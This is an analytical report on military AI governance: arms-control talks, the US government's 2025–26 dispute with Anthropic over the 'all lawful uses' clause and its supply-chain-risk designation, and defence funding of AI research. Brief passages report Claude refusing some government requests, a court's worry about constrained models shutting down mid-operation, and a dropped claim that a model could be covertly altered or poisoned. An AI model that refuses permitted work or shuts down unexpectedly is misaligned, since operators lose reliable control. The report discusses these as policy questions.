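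The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) attributed the weak outcome to Russian opposition, and the United States did not support binding rules either. A race model predicts roughly this, because the states that expect to gain most from the weapons would lose most from limits. Ukraine is an exception, because it depends on drones to survive but was among the states that supported or were open to a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Its government may value support from European states that want a treaty, or may expect the rules to still permit the modest autonomy its drones use.

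Diplomacy outside the UN has lost support from the largest powers. Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023 to agree on voluntary principles. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's call to action. In 2024, the United States endorsed the second summit's document, but China did not. Reuters reported that neither country signed at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and that only 35 of the 85 countries present did. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments face a prisoner's dilemma, because they want responsible limits but do not want to restrain themselves while their adversaries carry on.

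Even a binding treaty would need some way to catch cheats. If a state can break the rules secretly, its rivals must assume that it might, so they still have reason to race. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare AI with nuclear weapons. Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nobody has a comparable test for AI. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

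Limits on autonomous weapons are also hard to verify, because a software update can make a semi-autonomous drone autonomous soon after an inspection. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that outsiders often cannot tell how involved a person was in a particular attack, so observing the drone in combat may not help. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC wants, would be somewhat easier to check because investigators can see whom a weapon struck, even if they cannot establish who or what selected the target.

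Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for full arms control, and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through transparency and cooperation without setting limits. The race models imply that states should choose carefully what to reveal. A state that shows how it tests its weapons and reports its accidents gives rivals reason to believe that it isn't cutting corners. But if it shows exactly how capable the weapons are, a close rival in a decisive race may respond by cutting more corners.

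## How governments press AI companies to drop limits on use

A government that believes it is in a race has a reason to want AI companies to remove their limits on use. It can offer money, insist on a contract clause, buy from a more willing rival, shut a company out of defence work or compel it by law. In 2025 and 2026 the US government used or threatened to use each of these methods on Anthropic. The lawsuits that followed made public much of the correspondence, so this pressure is unusually well documented.

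### Money and the "all lawful uses" clause

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring its models into the department's work. Google, OpenAI and xAI won agreements with the same ceiling that summer.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted the history of the government's use of Claude in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 it allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Officials did not treat those two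 limits as a danger at the time, and they granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting while both were in force.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept an "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions, but not the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Hegseth's strategy memo made the clause compulsory.

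The limits that Anthropic gave up are better evidence of what pressure does than the two famous ones it kept. The Pentagon demanded a change, a contract depended on it, and the company largely complied. Few other cases connect a government's demand so directly to the loss of a limit. However, Lin found that Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude and has no technical means of enforcing its policy, so dropping a restriction changed what the Pentagon had promised to do but not how Claude behaves.

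Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the remaining limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, between December and March. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. A more reliable model would weaken the case against autonomous weapons, but it would strengthen the case against mass surveillance, because it could search more data for less money.

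### Replacement by a more willing rival

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February 2026. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said he had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei announced that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

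The threat to buy elsewhere was credible. On 27 February, hours after the government cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said it had kept three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions like those of a social credit system.

The contract binds the Pentagon less than that list suggests. The passages OpenAI published let the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, but bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department's Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, and the Pentagon can rewrite it, so this limit mostly commits the department to follow its own rules. Within days, after public criticism, OpenAI added wording that rules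 out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Because this covers only intentional surveillance, an agency could still pick up information about Americans while looking for something else.

OpenAI also relied on technical controls. It said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety filters and involve its own security-cleared staff. These measures could restrain the Pentagon more than a contract clause, because a filter can block a request that nobody would have reported. Amodei dismissed them as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was not a neutral judge, because he had just lost the business to OpenAI, but outsiders cannot check OpenAI's claim without seeing how its filters work on a classified network.

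Google's decisions show how much the market had changed. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. In April 2026 hundreds of employees asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work, but the company signed a contract anyway. The Information reported that the contract lets the government use Google's models for any lawful purpose. It reportedly adds that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 uses the same flexible word, "appropriate", to describe human judgment.

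On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI on its classified networks with companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

Employees of rival companies also took Anthropic's side in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief from OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity. In the San Francisco case, 38 people from large AI companies warned that the government's measures would discourage experts from debating the technology's risks. Their employers signed contracts anyway. An employee protest can make a company give up a contract, as it did in 2018, but the government can then turn to another supplier. With several suppliers of similar quality available, protests would have to succeed at all of them at once.

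Replacing Claude was harder than Hegseth implied. He allowed six months for the change, and the armed forces used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report summarised by the website Freedom Bunker. A company whose product is hard to replace can hold out for longer, which probably helps explain why Anthropic refused terms that others accepted.

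### Exclusion from the supply chain

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth said he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the armed forces could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to defence.

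Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. One, section 3252 of the US legal code, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. The other, section 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The legal analysis site Lawfare explained that exclusion under FASCSA could extend to all federal contracts. It found only one earlier publicly reported use of either power.

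Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier he had called the company an "unacceptable national security threat" in the four-page memo that justified the designation.

Within days of the measures, the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began removing Claude. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic to ask how the measures affected them. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would eliminate between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The $200 million contract was a minor inducement by comparison. Exclusion was powerful because it threatened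 to drive away Anthropic's other customers.

The measures never had their full effect, because on 26 March Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the section 3252 designation. Only the FASCSA designation stayed in force. The dispute did not ruin Anthropic, which listed its shares on Nasdaq in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. But a smaller company, or one that had lost its first request for an injunction, might not have held out for a month.

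### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic challenged the two designations on 9 March, one in San Francisco and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Lin read this as covering covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that officials had skipped required steps. They had not told Congress which milder measures they had considered. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with the company.

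The government also changed its factual argument during the lawsuit. Michael had claimed in the memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, that the model does not change by itself, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government did not rebut this evidence. Its lawyers then dropped the claim and argued that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could attempt the same thing.

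Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the higher risk. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with the company. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, a right Anthropic had never contested.

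The D.C. Circuit had been sceptical of Anthropic from the start, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order, in which the three judges said Anthropic's refusal had prompted Hegseth's decision. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against letting judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. At the hearing in May, two of them questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

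On 25 September the same two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over how the statute defines a supply-chain risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

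The statutes' wording explains part of the difference. FASCSA covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the hostile acts listed before it, and that Hegseth therefore had to find malice. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority disagreed. The judges in the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates that change it. They also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

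Both courts applied the same First Amendment, so differences in wording cannot explain their disagreement about free speech. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The majority in Washington found "no causal connection" between that criticism and the designation, which it attributed to the failure of the negotiations. The courts were also judging different actions. Lin's case included the president's ban and the contractor boycott, which went far beyond any plausible security need and therefore looked more like punishment. After her ruling, the Pentagon told the appeals court that the two designations involved different authorities, scopes and processes, MLex (2026) reported.

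The majority and Lin also differed over how much to defer to the government in wartime. The war with Iran began within days of the dispute, and the majority thought this urgency excused the lack of an earlier hearing. Lin asked for evidence that the case itself was urgent and found none, partly because the Pentagon decides when to adopt a new model.

The majority's reading of "manipulate" is defensible on the text. Their finding on motive is harder to reconcile with the evidence, because Michael repeatedly complained about Anthropic's public statements in the memo that the government used to support both designations. The reading of the statute has wider consequences, though, because every company that trains a frontier model can influence how it behaves and so could meet this test. Whether a supplier was trusted or excluded would then depend mostly on the defence secretary's opinion of it.

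On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and leaves an American company with less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations receive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026).

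Two days later Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. In the remarks that Freedom Bunker reproduced, he complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Both are much broader than the two limits in Lin's account. He may have been referring to Anthropic's ordinary terms, or the two sides may never have agreed on what "lethal autonomous warfare" covers.

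### Who should decide what the armed forces may do

The Pentagon's case does not depend on the claim about sabotage. Voters choose the government, and legislators and judges limit what it may do, whereas Amodei is unelected. If each supplier adds its own rules, military policy will vary depending on whose software the military uses. Amodei accepted part of this argument, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

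Limits on use also create a practical problem, which *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) calls "operational uncertainty". Joel Thayer, whose brief supported the Pentagon in the appeals court, argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that an essential supplier should not reserve control over lawful uses. Under a ban on autonomous warfare, an officer planning an attack might have to guess how a company's lawyers would classify a drone, since its orders can decide whether it counts as autonomous. Michael testified that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to telephone for permission if it needed an exception. A ship's crew with 80 seconds to stop a missile would not have time to call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

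The Pentagon also questioned whether it could trust Anthropic. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, and Michael took this as a sign that the company might interfere. Before the designation, Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. A commander could still reasonably worry about a supplier asking such questions during a war, though a safety engineer could just as reasonably worry if the supplier never asked.

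Anthropic bases its case on its knowledge of the product. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing military expertise. Manufacturers often state what their products cannot safely do. An air force would not accuse an engine maker of seizing a veto for publishing a maximum temperature, for example. Anthropic's limits would be more binding, though, because a pilot in an emergency can exceed the maximum temperature without breaking a contract.

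The law also restrains the government less than the phrase "all lawful uses" suggests. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and surveillance law has gaps. The executive branch usually interprets the rules first, often in secret, so a company that accepts the clause agrees to uses it cannot foresee.

In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (quoted in Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). If that was the whole of its policy, the two limits would have barely restricted the department, and its objection was to letting a supplier set limits at all. But the Joint Staff's April doctrine described a possible need for fully autonomous systems, so the limit on weapons could have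 mattered while the technology was still in use.

The democratic argument is strong against a company that wants a permanent say in military policy. It is much weaker against a company that says its product is not ready, because the reliability of software does not depend on who was elected. The argument also does not justify punishing Anthropic with the designation. The Pentagon could simply have bought another model, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. Other developers would still have learned that safety limits may lose them a contract, but after the designation they had reason to fear losing their other customers as well.

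### Compulsion by law

Hegseth's other threat was to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept government orders and prioritize them over other customers' orders. Lin pointed out that this threat contradicted the designation. To use the act, Hegseth would have had to treat Claude as essential to national security, but days later he declared Anthropic a danger to national security.

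He never used the act, so no court has decided whether it could have achieved what he wanted. Requiring Anthropic to deliver an existing model on new terms would have been the easier case, because the company's two limits were in the contract. Requiring its engineers to retrain Claude to refuse less would have been much closer to requiring a new product. Trump's post of 27 February made a vaguer threat of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out.

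China's government has broader powers to compel companies to cooperate. Two laws support its policy of military-civil fusion. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and a 2010 defence mobilisation law allows the state to requisition civilian resources. Chinese companies may often cooperate willingly, for money or out of patriotism, and outsiders cannot tell how often officials have to insist.

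No Chinese AI company is known to have publicly refused the army and taken the government to court, but Chinese companies may still be under pressure. A company that expects to lose such a dispute has little reason to write a limit into its terms, so very strong pressure may leave little evidence. In the United States, Anthropic was able to publish its refusal, obtain an injunction within three weeks of suing and keep most of its customers. The ruling in Washington narrows this difference between the two countries, although Anthropic can still criticise the government and appeal.

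### What happened to the companies' safety commitments

Three large developers loosened important commitments between 2024 and 2026, while military interest in their models was growing. The evidence that the Pentagon was responsible differs from one company to the next.

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. The company then removed those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted clearer rules and that the old ones could have blocked useful national security work, such as tools for cyber defence. Its $200 million Pentagon agreement followed in June 2025. No public evidence shows that an official demanded the change, though the sequence would fit a company preparing to seek military customers.

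In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promises not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In a blog post explaining the decision, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead its development and that companies and governments should work together on national security. They did not mention pressure from any particular customer, although the Pentagon was already buying Google's cloud services.

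The timing is most suggestive at Anthropic, where a new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. The policy sets out the safeguards that the company's models need as they become more capable. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under the new version it would no longer do so without a significant lead over its competitors. The company reasoned that stopping alone, while less careful developers carried on, would not make the world safer.

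The shared date is probably a coincidence. The policy concerns catastrophic risks from the models themselves, while Hegseth was demanding changes to the rules for military customers. A comprehensive rewrite must also have begun well before the meeting. And Anthropic publicly rejected his terms two days later, which it probably would not have done if it had weakened the policy to please him. Commercial rivalry explains the change better. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading developer can be only as careful as its lead allows, and Anthropic wrote almost the same condition into its policy.

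The Pentagon's influence is much clearer in the companies' contracts than in their safety work. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use after the department told it to, and OpenAI and Google accepted versions of the lawful-use clause after Hegseth made it compulsory. None of this shows that any of the three companies tested its models less, or moved staff away from safety research, because the Pentagon wanted it to.

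Some of the effect may never be visible. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without warning. A company with that fear can leave a limit out of its next proposal without publicly abandoning it, so a court would have no dispute to examine.

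## How defence money changes what AI researchers work on

Hegseth's threats affected a company that already had a product. Research money has its effect earlier, when a professor or a young company is choosing a problem to work on. Its influence is harder to see, because scientists who choose a project for its funding rarely record what they would have worked on otherwise.

### Grants that choose the problem

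The Pentagon was one of the first large funders of academic AI, and some universities still depend on its money. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) reports that Carnegie Mellon University, a leading centre of AI research, gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon. Few universities come close to that figure. Much of the money may go to the Software Engineering Institute, which Carnegie Mellon runs and the Pentagon sponsors.

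Widder and colleagues collected 7,187 documents from Pentagon calls for research proposals between 2007 and 2023. They used software to find the calls about AI and then read a selection closely. Many were for "basic research", which the Pentagon defines as a search for knowledge without specific applications in mind.

In practice, officials often had applications in mind. Under the 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, researchers could propose "blue sky" work, but it had to relate to long-term national security needs. When the Army called for basic research on lidar, which measures distance with lasers, it suggested that the results could help aim artillery. In 2016 the Bush fellowship's neuroscience topic included brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from brain injuries. In later years, officials wanted interfaces that would connect soldiers with AI systems, and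 brain research that would inspire new kinds of AI. Neuroscientists who needed the money therefore had a good reason to shift their research toward these goals.

These calls show what officials wanted, which may differ from what researchers did. A mathematician can win a grant by describing her theorem as useful to the artillery, then do the work she had already planned. Widder and colleagues also chose their examples to illustrate a pattern, so the examples don't show how common it is. Academics also influenced officials, who began asking for particular AI techniques shortly after academics made them fashionable.

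Universities try to keep some distance from weapons by distinguishing between kinds of military work. Carnegie Mellon's computer scientists classify Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as military research but not weapons research because the university did not mount any weapons on it. But the vehicle would use the same navigation software if the Army added a gun later.

### Purchases, data, people and secrecy

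A purchase can create a market, beyond the single project that a grant pays for. In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in the US Air Force's awards to small businesses. From 2018 the Air Force ran two kinds of competition side by side. In conventional competitions, officials asked for a specific product, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In open ones, firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

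Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the ranking decided who won. Firms just above the cut-off were very similar to firms just below it, so later differences between them were probably due to the award. Howell and colleagues made this comparison using 2,283 firms that had not previously won such an award. Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of a later Pentagon contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, its chance of venture capital by 12 points and its chance of a patent by 8.9 points. These are large effects, with the increase for venture capital equal to 178% of the sample's average rate.

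Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, but they did create lock-in by raising a firm's chance of winning another award from the same programme. Jason Rathje, one of the researchers, worked for the Air Force, but the comparison relies on the evaluators' rankings, so it would have been hard to bias.

The open awards seem to work because investors read them as a sign that a very large customer is interested. Anduril, a weapons start-up founded in 2017, won its first federal contract through an open award in 2019. The award was tiny compared with the private money and engineering talent that followed. By the end of 2023 the company had at least $756 million in contracts, and in 2024 it beat Boeing and Lockheed Martin to a place in the Air Force's drone aircraft programme.

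Howell and colleagues did not measure whether any of the products were safe, but their results are relevant to how the Pentagon might buy safety tools. If officials specify a narrow testing tool, they may get the same contractors again, whereas firms that can propose their own methods may offer something new.

Armed forces also have data that nobody else has. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) expect the quality and scope of military datasets to be the main limit on autonomous weapons, because the algorithms are already public. Someone who wants to train a model to recognise camouflaged vehicles under fire needs an army's cooperation. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in January 2026 that allies would be able to train AI models on its combat data. Computing power gives governments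 less leverage than it once did, because the largest AI companies own far more of it than any university or most defence ministries.

The US military recruits both students and technology executives. The Bush fellowship is partly meant to train students for the defence workforce and to build long-term ties between their professors and the Pentagon. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer, as part-time lieutenant colonels. They were to advise the Army while keeping their civilian jobs.

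Military money can also restrict publication. American policy since 1985 has been to leave fundamental research unrestricted unless it is classified, but individual contracts may still restrict it. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) hired two historians, Roland and Shiman, to write about one of its AI programmes. In the preface to *Strategic Computing* (2002), they explain that their second contract required approval before they published anything. A new office director then withdrew support because he thought a favourable history would look like a whitewash and DARPA's enemies would use an unfavourable one against it. The historians found no sign of a cover-up, but they never got full access to the records.

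### What Strategic Computing left behind

DARPA's Strategic Computing programme is the best historical example of the Pentagon trying to steer AI. It started in 1983 and spent about $1 billion over ten years on chips, computer designs and "machine intelligence". DARPA planned three military applications: a driverless vehicle for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle-management software for the Navy. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains that the planners picked applications that the new technology could plausibly support and that would intrigue the armed services.

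Some computer scientists objected that the machines would not be reliable. In 1984 Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, warned that AI would fail in situations its designers had not foreseen, which are common in war. (Suchman is also one of the three researchers who studied the Pentagon's grant calls forty years later.)

DARPA did not get the machines it wanted. In an early demonstration in 1985, its driverless vehicle followed a road at walking pace. Roland and Shiman titled one part of their chapter on the vehicle "The Tyranny of the Demonstration". A contractor that must perform in public on a fixed date has an incentive to use methods that work on that day's road, even if they will not work on any other.

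John Alic reviewed the book in 2003 in *Computer technology*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He noted that the programme's goals kept changing and that its managers tried at least eight ways of organising it. After about 1990 the government merged it into a wider effort on supercomputers and networks, which had little to do with machine intelligence. Thinking Machines Corporation built the programme's best-known computers, and 90% of them went to federal agencies or defence contractors before the company went bankrupt. Alic found few civilian spin-offs, but thought it misleading to call the programme a failure, since complex technologies can take decades to mature.

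The skills and facilities lasted longer than the three applications. University researchers used a DARPA-funded service called MOSIS to get their chip designs manufactured cheaply. The programme also helped to fund Carnegie Mellon's work on driverless vehicles, which continued through later DARPA competitions and contributed to civilian self-driving cars. Defence money therefore changed what a generation of computer scientists worked on, even though it produced almost none of the intended weapons.

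### Does defence money displace private research?

Public money for defence research might reduce private research, either by replacing what companies would have spent anyway or by competing with them for the same engineers. *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) tested this with data on industries in the mostly rich OECD countries and on individual French firms.

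Because governments may favour industries that are already growing, a simple comparison would mislead. The researchers instead used the part of defence research spending that they could predict from changes in a country's overall military research budget. When a war or a change of government raises that budget, industries with close military ties, such as aerospace, receive more money for reasons unrelated to their own prospects.

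The study found that a 10% rise in government-funded research raised privately funded research in the same industry or firm by about 5% on average. This could be good or bad for AI safety. If defence money has this effect, a ministry that pays for targeting research gets more of it than it paid for. A ministry that pays for better testing might also get more, but nobody has measured that.

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, studied a much larger surge in research funding. During the Second World War, the US government's Office of Scientific Research and Development spent about half a billion dollars on more than 2,000 research contracts. Gross and Sampat traced the resulting inventions and found that places and technologies that had received more of this work patented more after the war than those that had received less. They also gained more high-tech companies and jobs.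 The effects lasted until at least the 1970s, long after the office had closed, because inventors and companies tend to settle near others in the same field.

Neither result applies directly to AI. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing in fiscal year 2024. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in American AI at about $109 billion in 2024. If Moretti and colleagues' average held for AI, an extra $180 million from the Pentagon would draw in more than $5 billion of private money, or about $30 for every public dollar. That is not believable, because companies are already spending on AI for commercial reasons and a small change in military research grants will barely affect the total.

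The wartime example also differs from AI in where the research took place. Bush's office paid for work in fields that had few companies, while AI already has a dense cluster around San Francisco. Gross and Sampat argue in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that parts of the wartime approach remain useful in a crisis, but caution against applying it to every other problem.

Defence research money therefore probably has little effect on how much frontier AI research gets done. It matters more where private money is scarce, as in university laboratories, small robotics companies and work with no obvious civilian buyer. The large drone purchases now planned could have a much bigger effect than grants, because investors would see a customer with tens of billions of dollars to spend. Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors have already formed partnerships with leading AI companies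 to build military applications on frontier models.

### How much of the money buys reliability

Military officials have often been more sceptical of AI than its promoters. In funding calls from 2017 and 2018 that Widder and colleagues read, officials complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, and some calls barred applicants from using it. The tone had changed by 2020 and 2021, when officials predicted in one call that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years, though they conceded that deep learning offers few guarantees about its behaviour.

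Widder and colleagues describe a rhetorical habit in which officials praise a technology, mention one remaining problem and use that problem to justify more spending. But anyone asking for safety research would argue the same way. The 2020 call on "Adaptive and Adversarial Machine Learning" described how tiny changes in operating conditions can defeat a model, a fault that civilian safety researchers also want to fix.

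The Pentagon publishes no total for its spending on assurance, meaning work to establish that a system will behave as intended. The best-known attempt to measure something close to it is a 2021 analysis of the Pentagon's science and technology budget by Margarita Konaev and Husanjot Chahal of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They found 789 research items related to autonomy and 287 related to AI. Only 18 of the autonomy items (about 2%) and 11 of the AI items (about 4%) mentioned the word "trust".

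The count is crude because a project on resisting enemy interference might improve reliability without using the word "trust", and a project that uses the word might aim only to make soldiers more willing to rely on a machine. Still, the figures are low enough to suggest that few programme managers saw trust as a problem worth naming. Later budgets don't make the comparison easier. For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon requested about $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, broken down by type of vehicle with a further amount for software, but gave no figure for assurance.

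DARPA's assurance programmes have produced useful work. Explainable AI, which ran from 2017 to 2021, paid university and company teams to build models that give reasons for their outputs. In tests, explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and explanations that took effort to understand could make performance worse. This matters for automation bias because armed forces might otherwise assume that explanations will keep operators alert.

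Another programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, studied attacks such as printed patterns that make a camera system misidentify an object. Its teams released a testbed called Armory and helped develop IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and civilian researchers can use both for free. Researchers in the Assured Autonomy programme developed ways to monitor systems that learn, and tested some on software that uses a camera to steer a taxiing aircraft. DARPA has since started programmes on mathematical guarantees for AI, on judging autonomous weapons against military ethics, and on attacking battlefield AI to find its weaknesses.

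This research has helped people measure failures more than prevent them. Nobody can yet make an image-recognition model immune to deliberate deception. Most of the programmes also dealt with cameras and vehicles rather than the alignment of general-purpose models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 came closer to alignment. It called for a programme, led by the defence agency DARPA, on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control of AI systems and robustness, which are all central topics in AI safety.

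Defence money funds safety research, and some of that research benefits civilians. The available figures do not show that it funds much relative to the Pentagon's spending on autonomy.

### Predictions of a more closed field

Simmons-Edler and colleagues made the best-known argument that autonomous weapons will harm AI research. They argued that once these weapons become central to national defence, governments will treat machine learning and robotics as critical military technologies. They expected publication controls, limits on scientists' visas and travel, more public funding for dual-use topics (those with both military and civilian applications) and closer ties between universities, companies and armed forces. In 2024, they thought autonomous weapons might take a central role within five to ten years, so it is early to check their predictions in 2025 and 2026.

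They also thought that most controls would fail. Shield AI, which makes the V-Bat drone, listed an onboard computer that performs 100 trillion operations per second. The American threshold for restricting chip exports was then 48 times as high, at 4,800 trillion. A rival that cannot buy the best chips for training chatbots can still buy or make one good enough for a drone, and the software is mostly public.

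Their prediction about publication has mostly not come true. American researchers do not have to submit ordinary AI papers to the government for approval. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May. Companies have become more secretive by their own choice. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers by up to six months to protect its commercial position. Such delays hinder people who want to study those methods much as a government ban would, but military demand did not cause them.

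The United States and China have both increased restrictions on travel and scientific collaboration. They renewed their science agreement in December 2024 but narrowed it to basic research and excluded critical technologies. In May 2025 the US State Department said it would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields, although President Trump later said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Simmons-Edler and colleagues had warned that such measures can backfire, citing Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States expelled in the 1950s and who then led China's rocket programme.

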